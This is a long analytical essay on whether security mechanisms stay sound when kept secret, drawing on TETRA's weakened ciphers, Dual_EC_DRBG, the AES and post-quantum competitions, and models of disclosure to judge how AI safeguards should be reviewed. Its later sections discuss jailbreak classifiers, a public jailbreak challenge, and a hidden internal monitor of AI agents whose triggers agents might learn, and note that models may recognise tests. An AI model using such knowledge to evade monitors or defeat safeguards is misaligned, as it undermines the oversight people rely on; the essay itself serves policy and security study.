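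The second critical flaw was in TEA1, the cipher for commercial users and for some police and military forces outside Europe. TEA1 takes an 80-bit key and immediately compresses it to 32 bits, leaving about 4.3 billion possible keys, which Meijer and colleagues searched in 52 seconds on one graphics card. They described the weakening as deliberate, and the press called it a backdoor.

ETSI did not dispute the weakness, but said in its statement of 24 July 2023 that export controls determine the strength of TETRA's encryption and that it did not consider this a backdoor. Murgatroyd told Zero Day that a cipher with 80 bits of real strength "wouldn't be exportable". The expert group that designed TEA1 included government members, and the committee in charge of the TETRA standard learned of the reduction only when it received the finished algorithm. An ETSI spokeswoman added that manufacturers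 knew about it and could have advised their customers. Murgatroyd agreed that the effective key length was not publicly available.

Murgatroyd also suggested that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. The researchers tested this by running their search on a 1998 laptop with Windows 95, and found the key in 12.5 hours.

Cees Jansen, one of TEA1's developers, rejected the word "backdoor" for another reason. According to Crypto Museum, he argued that the reduction was in plain sight, so any company implementing the algorithm must have seen it. That is a fair point about manufacturers, but the utility buying the radios could not see the algorithm. Export rules can explain why TEA1 was weak, but not why its users believed they had 80-bit protection. Alich, Askeland and colleagues noted in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that a cipher with an openly declared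 32-bit key would have satisfied the rules just as well.

The insiders knew about the weakness in TEA1, so it is poor evidence that competent insiders overlook things. More expertise on the review panel would have changed nothing, because users lacked a reviewer who was free to tell them. After extracting the ciphers, Meijer and colleagues learned that outside researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it.

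Repair was slow and only partly possible. The researchers told the Dutch national cybersecurity centre in December 2021, ETSI released a revised standard in October 2022, and the findings became public in July 2023. Manufacturers wrote updates for the flaw in how radios keep time, but not for every model. Repairing TEA1 would make it incompatible with existing radios, so ETSI advised adding end-to-end encryption, a second layer that protects a message from one user to the other.

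### ETSI's reversal and the findings of 2025

By the time of the July interview, ETSI had three new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, and planned to keep them secret too. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended this. He answered "I don't know" when asked why ETSI did not publish the ciphers anyway, since it was free to do so.

Customers, security specialists and some of ETSI's own members objected. In October 2023 about 30 member organisations agreed unanimously to publish all seven ciphers and the authentication algorithms, according to Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*. ETSI announced the decision the next month, explaining that public scrutiny lets people find and mitigate flaws "before widespread deployment occurs", though the old ciphers had already been in use for more than 25 years.

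Publication followed in 2024, and analysis soon revealed weaknesses. TEA7, the successor to TEA1 for commercial users, takes a 192-bit key, but Alich and colleagues report that its effective strength is 56 bits. TEA4, an older cipher that few networks use, also has an effective strength of 56 bits. TEA6 contains an odd component that makes a key search about 500 times easier than it needed to be. Some of this weakening is deliberate, as TEA1's was, but customers can now learn of it before buying.

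TETRA's end-to-end encryption remained closed. Meijer and colleagues had warned in 2023 that they could not vouch for it, because the products were proprietary and very hard to obtain for independent review. In 2025 the same team extracted one of these products from a Sepura radio. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports six new flaws, the most serious being a variant that cuts a 128-bit AES key to 56 bits. The researchers could also insert false speech into an encrypted conversation, according to Chaos Computer Club's talk summary, *The WHY, the How, the What. An assessment of TETRA End-to-end*.

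One high-end graphics card could search 2⁵⁶ keys in roughly a month, if the weakening step adds little work. This estimate uses the speed of 2³⁴·⁶⁴ AES keys a second that Tezcan and Leander (2025) list for one such card in *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA*.

So some users who followed the advice to protect themselves against one secretly weakened cipher may have bought another. Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025) relays that it is unclear who uses the weak variant, or whether they know it is weak. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* adds that a remedy for the 2023 timekeeping flaw had proved insufficient, so outside review was useful for checking the repairs too.

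### Designs that their authors published first

AES came out of a public competition. The American standards agency NIST asked for designs in 1997, and 15 teams had submitted ciphers by the following summer. Anyone could read the designs, and each team had a reason to break the others'. Cryptographers described an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's candidate, at the same 1998 conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose five finalists in 1999, picked the Belgian design Rijndael in 2000 and made it the standard in November 2001.

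AES has held up. The best-known attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key, from *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011), takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key. That is four times faster but still impractical. The security of MIFARE Classic fell by a far larger factor in its first few months of public scrutiny.

Published designs fared worse in NIST's later competition for post-quantum cryptography, which began in 2016 and sought replacements for the public-key methods that a large quantum computer would break. NIST accepted 69 submissions for the first round. Researchers had broken nearly half of them by the end of 2022, according to Daniel Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), which counts a submission as broken if its smallest version had fallen below the required strength.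 They included Rainbow, a digital signature scheme that had reached the final round. Ward Beullens broke its smallest version in 2022, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*.

Publication does not make designers more competent. Bernstein's count suggests that specialists get their designs wrong very often, even when they know the whole field will examine them. This supports the premise in one respect, because there is little reason to think a company's private designers do better.

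SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, is the most awkward case for anyone who trusts public review. Specialists had studied its underlying idea since 2011, and on 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round of evaluation. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, describing an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. All the necessary mathematics was in print before SIKE existed, but nobody in the field had made the connection.

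Public study was hardly quicker at finding a break, taking about eleven years for SIKE compared with about thirteen for MIFARE Classic. But by the time of the breaks, a billion chips contained MIFARE Classic's cipher, CRYPTO1, while SIKE was still a candidate. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, they combined it with a conventional method that would have kept the traffic safe by itself. The competition protected users mainly by delaying adoption. SIKE's history suggests that if outsiders test an AI safeguard for a few weeks before launch and find no flaws, their result is little evidence that the safeguard is secure.

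Public review also has to continue after adoption. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards from the same NIST competition. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems and one describes a new attack. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers want.

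The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same month. The panel found that the attack does not break either standard, but expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. In its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), published on 3 December, NIST said it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

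This first assessment could be wrong, and it allows for worse findings later. But the panel could check the attack against the designs, because NIST had published both standards in full in August 2024. If someone had announced a new attack on TETRA-like ciphers in 2019, independent experts would have had to extract the ciphers from a radio before they could tell whether the attack affected TETRA.

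### Whether broken schemes get all the papers

Researchers publish when they break something. Someone who spends a year on a proprietary cipher and finds it sound has little to show for it, and may never mention the work. The published cases could therefore be the worst of a large number of secret designs, most of them sound, in which case they are weak evidence about the typical one.

TETRA offers a partial check, because Meijer and colleagues extracted three ciphers together and reported on all of them. TEA1 is so weak that one older graphics card can break it in under a minute. They found no serious weakness in TEA2, which European emergency services use, or in TEA3, its counterpart for the rest of the world. Both use all 80 bits of their keys. Tezcan and Leander calculated that trying every TEA3 key within a year would take about 1.36 million high-end graphics cards. Designers working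 in secret can evidently produce respectable ciphers when they are allowed to.

ETSI overstated this result. Its July 2023 statement claimed that "extensive analysis" had found no weaknesses in TEA2 and TEA3. Meijer and colleagues had called their work an initial assessment, and they discouraged the use of TEA3 until someone had examined it further. TEA3 uses a substitution table, which replaces each byte with another. The table gives the same output for two different inputs, which good designs of this kind avoid. A cryptographer told Zero Day that this "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected a published attack within a year. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers about it, and they said it was not a problem.

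The government cryptographers seem to have been right so far. Alich and colleagues carried out the first in-depth public study of TEA3 and could not turn the odd table into an attack. More strangely, they found that the part of the cipher that processes the key splits into two 40-bit halves, so its output repeats after roughly 2⁴⁰ steps at most, when a better design could have approached 2⁸⁰. This would permit a slightly faster attack than the usual methods if the cipher's public starting value were 32 bits long, but it is 29 bits long. The later version of their study, *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3*, still contains no practical attack.

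Looking at whole groups of products is another way around the selection problem. Verdult and Garcia's four immobilisers were the widely used ones with proprietary ciphers, and all four failed. According to Garcia's biography in the same article, he also helped find vulnerabilities in the four most widely used contactless smart cards, including MIFARE Classic. Eight failures out of eight are hard to explain by selective publication. However, the groups are small, and someone who already knew the results chose what to include in them. Results from products built for a price-sensitive market also may not apply to better-funded secret designs such as military ciphers, which hardly appear in the public record.

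The objection therefore rules out any claim about how often secret designs fail, including any use of the car-key record as a failure rate for AI safeguards. It is weaker against the premise, which requires only that insiders' approval was an unreliable sign of soundness. Before 2023, a buyer could not tell that TEA3 would hold up and TEA1 would not, since both had the same advertised key length and had gone through the same ETSI process.

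### Dual_EC_DRBG

Open standards have also failed, one in much the same way as TEA1. Dual_EC_DRBG generated random numbers from which computers make keys. The US National Security Agency promoted it, and NIST included it in a published standard in 2006. At a cryptography conference in August 2007, two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen two of its constants could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable. They did not claim that anyone had done so.

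Because the standard was public, outsiders identified the danger about a year after NIST issued it, even though the decisive fact, how the agency had picked the constants, remained secret. TEA1's users waited more than 25 years for a similar warning.

The warning had little effect. NIST left the generator in its standard, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in a widely used software library. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and removed it from the draft revision of the standard the following April. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) traced part of the tampering to 2012, five years after Shumow and Ferguson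 publicly explained the risk. An intruder had replaced one of the generator's constants, apparently to read customers' encrypted traffic.

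## When openness helps defenders more than attackers

Shumow and Ferguson's warning about Dual_EC was public, so both Juniper's engineers and the intruder who later tampered with Juniper's firewalls could read it. The argument's third premise is that this kind of openness helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Historical cases cannot establish whether that is true, so several researchers have modeled the problem, and the best-known model predicts that openness helps both sides equally.

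### Anderson's equivalence theorem

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson writes that opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. He first proved the result in 2002. In his theorem, open and closed systems differ only in how hard it is to find and fix a flaw.

The theorem starts from engineers' observation that people must test a large program for at least 100,000 hours before it will run an average of 100,000 hours between failures. Testers find the obvious flaws first, and each further flaw takes longer to find.

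Let *ε* be the rate at which testing finds a particular flaw, so a flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find on average has *ε* = 1/1,000. After *t* hours the flaw has escaped notice with probability exp(−*εt*). The program's failure rate is the sum of *ε* × exp(−*εt*) over all its flaws. Anderson argues that a well-tested program has a particular mix of flaws, with a density of *K*/*ε*. This means that about as many flaws take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as take 1,000 to 10,000. The sum then becomes

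∫ *ε* × (*K*/*ε*) × exp(−*εt*) d*ε* = *K*/*t*,

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.

Suppose that secrecy makes every flaw *λ* times harder to find. In *t* hours, testers then do only as much useful work as they would have done in *t*/*λ* hours with the design in front of them. Anyone who had the design could therefore find the remaining flaws at a rate of *λK*/*t*. Attackers do not have it either, so they work *λ* times more slowly and find flaws at a rate of *K*/*t*, the same as for the open system.

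For example, the table shows how many hours an attacker would need, on average, to find a flaw, assuming 10,000 hours of testing, *K* = 1 and *λ* = 5. Anderson cites an estimate that *λ* is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

| | Attackers have the design | Attackers lack the design |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers had the design** | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| **Testers lacked the design** | 2,000 | 10,000 |

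Attackers need 10,000 hours of work whether the design is published or hidden from everyone. They need five times as long if only the testers have the design, and one-fifth as long if the testers worked without the design, which then leaks.

The 50,000-hour case matches the weak reading of the argument for review, in which independent experts examine a mechanism that the public never sees. This reading therefore does not depend on the third premise, but it does require reviewers who can keep what they learn away from attackers.

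However, this advantage shrinks if people without the design do most of the testing. Anderson points out that tens of thousands of trial users without the source code soon outnumber the few dozen employees who have it. Even with *λ* = 100, the users' testing quickly comes to contribute more than the employees'.

### What breaks the tie

The theorem assumes that a system has enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent and found at random, and that each is fixed immediately. Anderson did not think real systems were like this. He compared the result to the theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. In practice, because of small differences in auction rules, the British and Danish governments raised huge sums from mobile phone licences while the Dutch and Austrian governments raised very little. Such a theorem is useful because it shows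 which departures from the ideal to look for, and Anderson lists many.

Some factors favour open systems. Programmers may write more carefully when they expect strangers to read their code, which lowers *K*. Users of open products may also report faults more willingly. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, and so should have had far more testing, but each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson inferred that better code or more effective testing compensated for Linux's smaller user base. Companies also have reasons to neglect repairs, such as the rush to market and the embarrassment of admitting a flaw. After Anderson's group warned one vendor of a flaw, the vendor spent the entire grace period before publication arguing about which department was to blame.

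Other factors favour closed systems. When an academic publishes a new kind of attack, an attacker can search open code for places where it applies, but has to build tests to try it on a closed program. Attackers can also see which parts of open code are new, and new parts contain most of the flaws. A vendor who gives testers the source code has to pay for many more repairs to reach the same reliability. Volunteers tend to check what interests them, so the dull parts of a product, which the least experienced programmers often write, may get less attention from them than from a hostile government.

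Related flaws can help either attackers or defenders. The security processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs were obscure for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. But when most flaws are the same kind, defenders can develop tools against all of them, as they did for a common type of memory error. Anderson adds that software may grow faster than anyone can test it, that customers delay installing fixes, and that defenders may leave the work to one another.

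The quality of the testers matters as well as their number. Anderson found that evaluators paid by the vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than the competitors and research students who attacked the product after release. This is a reason for caution about the weak reading, because a reviewer who has the full design but little wish to embarrass the client may be less useful than a hostile outsider who lacks the design.

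Having many rare flaws favours attackers whether the design is open or not. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, where finding any particular one would take a billion hours. An attacker needs only one flaw and finds it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, and so has roughly a 0.1% chance of having already fixed the one the attacker found. Eric Rescorla, whom Anderson cites, concluded that disclosing and fixing such flaws might do net harm, because repaired copies would hardly be safer while unrepaired copies would become easy to attack. This worry applies less to a closed AI model, since its developer runs every copy and can update them all.

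The assumption that repairs remove flaws may also not hold for AI safeguards. If retraining a classifier fixes one weakness and creates another, more testing does not reliably lower the failure rate, and publishing the weaknesses mostly informs attackers.

### Who chooses to look

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity*, study a different asymmetry, in who decides to examine a system at all. In their model, each hacker chooses one system and hopes to be the first to find a flaw in it. Honest hackers report what they find, and criminals exploit it. An open system costs nothing to examine, while a closed one has a cost *k*. If *V* is the value of a flaw to the hacker, the closed system is the better choice when

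*V* × (*p*₍closed₎ − *p*₍open₎) > *k*,

where each *p* is the hacker's chance of being first. Suppose that *k* is 2 and that a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 4 to an honest researcher. The criminal will choose the closed system if it improves the chance of being first by more than 20 percentage points. The researcher needs an improvement of more than 50. Criminals are therefore overrepresented among the people who examine closed systems.

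Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a criminal is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The proof assumes that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost. If everyone faces even a small cost, the result can fail when the number of hackers becomes very large, though Park and Park expect it to hold for realistic numbers. The model does not cover what happens after someone finds a flaw, so it cannot show whether a repair comes in time.

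The cost *k* is the same for honest hackers and criminals, but a developer can lower it specifically for honest people by paying for reports, promising not to sue and giving reviewers access. Park and Park count bounties and legal promises as part of openness, but a developer can offer both without publishing a design. Their result is therefore a stronger argument against obstructing researchers than against keeping a design confidential.

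### Swire's model of hidden defences

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, asked why armies hide their defences while cryptographers publish theirs. His example in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) was a pit covered with leaves, which works well against the first trespasser but badly against later ones if the first survives and tells them where it is.

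In this model, how much a defender gains from hiding something depends on how well it works against a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each, and how readily they share what they learn. Swire gives the example of a program with twelve possible routes in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. A hacker with one copy has a one-in-twelve chance of getting in, but a hacker with twelve copies can try every route and then tell everyone else which one works. Swire concluded that secrecy was a poor defence for firewalls, packaged software and encryption, because attackers could easily try again and again.

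A defender can also change the defence between attacks. Moving the pits every night makes yesterday's map useless, so every attack is like a first attack. Giving each user a different cryptographic key has the same effect. Swire suggested shipping software in many slightly different versions for this reason, but noted that each change could introduce new faults.

Surveillance is the main exception. A trespasser who falls into a pit reveals it to anyone watching, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing unless the owner publishes the pictures. The camera may stay hidden even after many attacks, so keeping it secret remains useful.

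These variables show how much disclosure helps attackers. The final version of Swire's model, from 2004, also considers how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the model's conclusion that disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use a product, when nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to install a fix. It helps defenders least in an army, which knows who its defenders are and can give them orders.

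A closed AI model faces attackers like those on the internet, who are numerous, anonymous and in touch with one another, but its defenders are more like an army. One company runs the model, can check a reviewer's identity and can order a repair. By Swire's criteria, hiding the model's design may therefore gain little, and publishing it may gain less than it would for software that millions of people install themselves.

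The model has no numbers, and some of its variables are hard to judge. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* pointed out that a defender who underestimates how much attackers learn will make bad decisions. In a comment on the post, Swire agreed that learning was often hard to estimate and called surveillance "the one clear area".

### The objection from security practitioners

Swire posted the 2004 paper to Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security specialists. Dave Aitel (2004), in *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, called it "academic fluff" and said that analogies between the physical world and computing did not work at all. He argued that people know when someone has stolen a chair but may not know when someone has broken into their computer.

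Aitel's more specific complaint was about the program that freezes. In a second message, Aitel explained that someone looking for flaws runs the program on their own machine, out of the owner's sight, and can restore it to an earlier state at any time, so they never need a second copy. Swire had used "attack" for both this private study and an attempt on someone else's live system, but a hidden trap affects the two very differently.

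Swire answered in *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004) that the comparison was meant to explain such differences. Computer attacks are usually numerous, and attackers learn from them and share the lessons, but the same is true of some physical attacks. That seems a fair defence of the variables. Aitel was still right that counting attempts is not enough, because it also matters whether the attacker controls the target.

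Aitel mentioned web applications as one of the few cases in which people look for flaws in a program that runs on someone else's computer. Closed AI models are another such case. Attackers have to send their attempts to the developer, who can record and limit them and close accounts. The objection is therefore weaker for closed models than it was for the software of 2004, unless someone steals the safeguard or builds a good substitute.

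Freedom to Tinker's *Security by Obscurity* argued that Swire's puzzle was partly a misunderstanding, since cryptographers also keep secrets but are more selective about which ones. An army sending a troopship across an ocean cannot encrypt the ship, so it has to hide the route. Developers who rely on refusal training and classifiers are in much the same position.

### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

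In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, and held back the full version because it feared people would use it to write fake news and reviews. Critics answered with arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy of the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them noted that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

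Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that the critics had adopted computer security's conclusions along with its vocabulary. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Other fields lack such fixes. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

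Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be more like the locks. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that in AI, publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than in computer security.

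Under their framework, the effect of publishing depends on how much each side would have learned anyway, whether it can use the information, whether a good defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread. Publication most helps people who can use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. That group is especially large for a working jailbreak prompt, because anyone who can copy text can try it.

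Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that gives people new abilities, such as generating convincing text. A flaw in a closed model's safeguard is more like a flaw in a website, because the developer can change the safeguard centrally without customers installing anything. A good fix may not exist, though, and Shevlane and Dafoe would ask if the weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system". Their argument is therefore a reason for caution about publishing flaws, but little reason to keep reviewers out.

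Later work has mostly kept this caution. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) repeated the tentative view that publication would increasingly favour attackers as models became more capable, though it was about releasing whole models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which deals more directly with safeguards, recommends publishing overall results but giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Published test prompts help attackers, and they can also end up in a model's training data, which makes a good score on the test less meaningful.

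Disclosure can help attackers even in software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that researchers had fully disclosed with attacks on flaws whose disclosure was limited, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. This evidence concerns particular flaws, and publishing a general description of how a safeguard works helps attackers much less.

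### A public chat safeguard and an internal monitor

The table applies Swire's variables to two example safeguards at the same company. One is the classifier on a public chat model that receives five million requests a day. The other is a monitor that reads records of AI agents' work inside the company and alerts staff to suspicious conduct.

| | Public chat safeguard | Internal monitor |
|---|---|---|
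| Value of secrecy against a first attack | Some | High, if the target does not know what triggers an alert |
| Number of attacks | Very large | Few by outsiders, perhaps many by agents |
| Learning from each attack | High, because the answer shows whether it worked | Low, if staff handle alerts discreetly |
| Sharing among attackers | Fast and cheap | Rare |
| Ability to change the defence | High, but a new classifier may share old flaws | High, with the same limit |
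| Outside help that publication would attract | Considerable, because anyone can test the model | Little, because few people can reach the monitor |

If only one chat request in 100,000 were an attempted jailbreak, the classifier would face 50 attempts a day. A hidden trick that stopped 99% of them would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in the first two days, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent. In the prompt injection tests on Claude Opus 4.5 described earlier, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts was well below the 99% that independence would imply. Repeated attempts still helped the attackers a great deal, and attackers of a public model can also share what works.

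Keeping the chat classifier's general design secret therefore gives limited protection, and publishing the design would let more people suggest improvements. The company may still want to hide the design from competitors. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later article in which Swire treats that motive as largely independent of security. The company does, however, have good reason to keep working jailbreaks confidential, at least until it has a fix.

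The monitor is more like Swire's hidden camera. A dishonest employee, or an intruder with a stolen account, could use a published list of its triggers to avoid them. The AI agents, a less familiar kind of adversary, may work under the monitor thousands of times a day, but they learn little about it unless its alerts influence their training or a description of it gets into their training data. Publication would make such a description more likely to get into the training data and would do little to help defenders.

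But the secrecy that protects the monitor also keeps outsiders from testing it. Millions of users try the chat classifier, and some of its failures become public. When the monitor misses something, there may be no complaint or record of the failure. Aitel raised the same difficulty about computer break-ins. Swire also warned that organisations that face no market test tend to keep more secret than is good for society. The monitor faces no such test, because customers never see it and so cannot reject a poor one. The company could reasonably refuse to publish its monitor, but that does not justify refusing a trusted reviewer who would stage examples of misconduct and count how many the monitor catches.

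## Who reviews a closed system, and with what access

A company may be justified in keeping its monitor or classifiers secret, provided that someone it does not control can test them. The argument's fourth premise is that outside reviewers can get the access and independence they need, and can tell failure from success. Access and independence depend largely on contracts between reviewers and developers, and the public rarely sees the terms.

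### Four questions about independence

A reviewer can work for a separate organisation and still be under the developer's influence. A review's independence depends partly on who picks the reviewers, what they are allowed to see, who pays them, and who decides what the public learns.

A developer can affect the result at each of these points without asking anyone to lie. It can shop around for a lenient firm, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement. It can show reviewers only the strongest part of a system. Reviewers it pays may hope for more work, which may help explain Anderson's poor opinion of evaluators paid by the vendor. It can keep a bad result private. The Bochum researchers who found the weakness in TEA1 were independent of ETSI, but they did not intend to publish, so their work did not help the people using the radios.

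In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It also says AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. A developer could meet these conditions and still choose its own reviewers and pay them a flat fee.

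Few reviews do well on all four questions, but a review can do badly on some and still reach the right answer, as one did in 1993.

### Skipjack and Clipper

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them with legal authorisation. The National Security Agency had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified the design. Because the public could not examine it, the government invited outside experts to study it and report their findings openly. The five who took part were Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman.

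Their *SKIPJACK Review: Interim Report*, published that July, found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher by a shortcut, or that anyone would break it in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. The second estimate is easy to reproduce. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than those of DES, the public standard of the day, so trying every key took 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much work. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, a Skipjack search would cost as much as a DES search did in 1993 after 24 halvings, or 36 years. The panel also concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret.

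The panel was only partly independent. The government picked its members. Maher worked for AT&T, which was planning to sell telephone equipment containing the chip, and Brickell worked for Sandia, a government-owned laboratory. The panel saw the full design and the agency's own evaluation of it, but five people could not repeat years of analysis in the weeks they had. The public could read the panel's conclusions but not the classified design, so readers had to take much of the report on trust.

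The panel seems to have been right about the cipher. After the government declassified Skipjack in June 1998, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. That left little margin, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. This gives some support to the weak reading of the argument for review, since a small group working in confidence assessed a secret design correctly.

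The rest of the Clipper system was weaker. With each call, the chip sent a block of data from which the government could recover the key, and the receiving chip would decrypt the call only if the block passed a check. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a determined user could get a false block accepted because the check had only 65,536 possible values. The user would then have Skipjack's full protection, and the government would be unable to listen. Officials replied that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would find easier ways. That was probably true, but the system's main purpose was to preserve wiretapping.

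Blaze found the flaw using a prototype encryption card, without seeing Skipjack's design. The panel had much deeper access, but to a different part of the system. Its members knew this, and in their report they described Skipjack as one component of a large, complex system and promised a final report on the rest, which does not seem to have been published. A newspaper reader in 1993 could easily have mistaken a verdict on the cipher for a verdict on the chip. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error" and warn AI auditors against it.

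### Testing an AI model from outside

Outside reviews of AI models take several forms. The table gives the usual answers to the four questions, though individual contracts vary.

| Kind of review | Who picks the reviewers | What they see | Who pays | Who decides what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private testing through an interface | The developer | Answers, sometimes also the model's written reasoning | Varies | Depends on the contract |
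| Government institute | The government, if the developer agrees to testing | Answers, sometimes also safeguards under development | Taxpayers | The institute and the developer |
| Public challenge | Participants volunteer | Answers | The developer, through prizes | Mostly the developer |
| Embedded assessment | The developer | Internal systems, staff and documents | Varies | Depends on the contract, often with redactions |

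In most outside testing before release, the developer lets testers send requests to a nearly finished model. This is a realistic test of a public chat model's safeguards, because most attackers will have the same access. If the developer also switches off the classifiers or supplies a version of the model that does not refuse, testers can measure how much protection each layer adds. This is hard to do when they can see only that a request was blocked.

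External reviewers often have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester with a few days may be able to try known methods but has little time to develop new ones or to check whether a strange result comes from a fault in the test.

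Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model is insufficient. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the first two points are hard to dispute. Those two points mostly concern a company's own use of its models, though, so they are weaker objections to testing a public-facing classifier through its interface.

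One advantage government institutes have over private testers is that taxpayers fund them, so they do not need a developer's fees. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, set up voluntary testing agreements with developers. But a voluntary agreement works only while the developer cooperates, and the UK institute reportedly had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before release.

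Institutes also answer to politicians. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including possible hidden behaviour in foreign models. In 2026 a directive from the same government led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so a developer might hesitate to reveal its weaknesses to CAISI. Brundage and colleagues require auditors to be free of political influence, which is difficult for a government institute.

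### A public challenge

A developer can also invite anyone to attack a safeguard. Anthropic did this in February 2025 with new classifiers meant to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons. Over about a week, participants tried to get past eight levels, each with a harmful question the model was supposed to refuse. Anthropic reported that 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The company paid $55,000 in prizes.

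An earlier version had done better. In an invitation-only programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all ten test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic changed it before the public challenge. The two results therefore come from different safeguards, and only the later one was close to something a company could sell.

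Participants in a public challenge select themselves, so a developer cannot exclude the people most likely to embarrass it. Their prize depends entirely on what they find, an arrangement the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would forbid for embedded evaluators. But the developer pays only when its safeguard fails, so participants have no financial reason to go easy on it, although they may be tempted to exaggerate a minor result.

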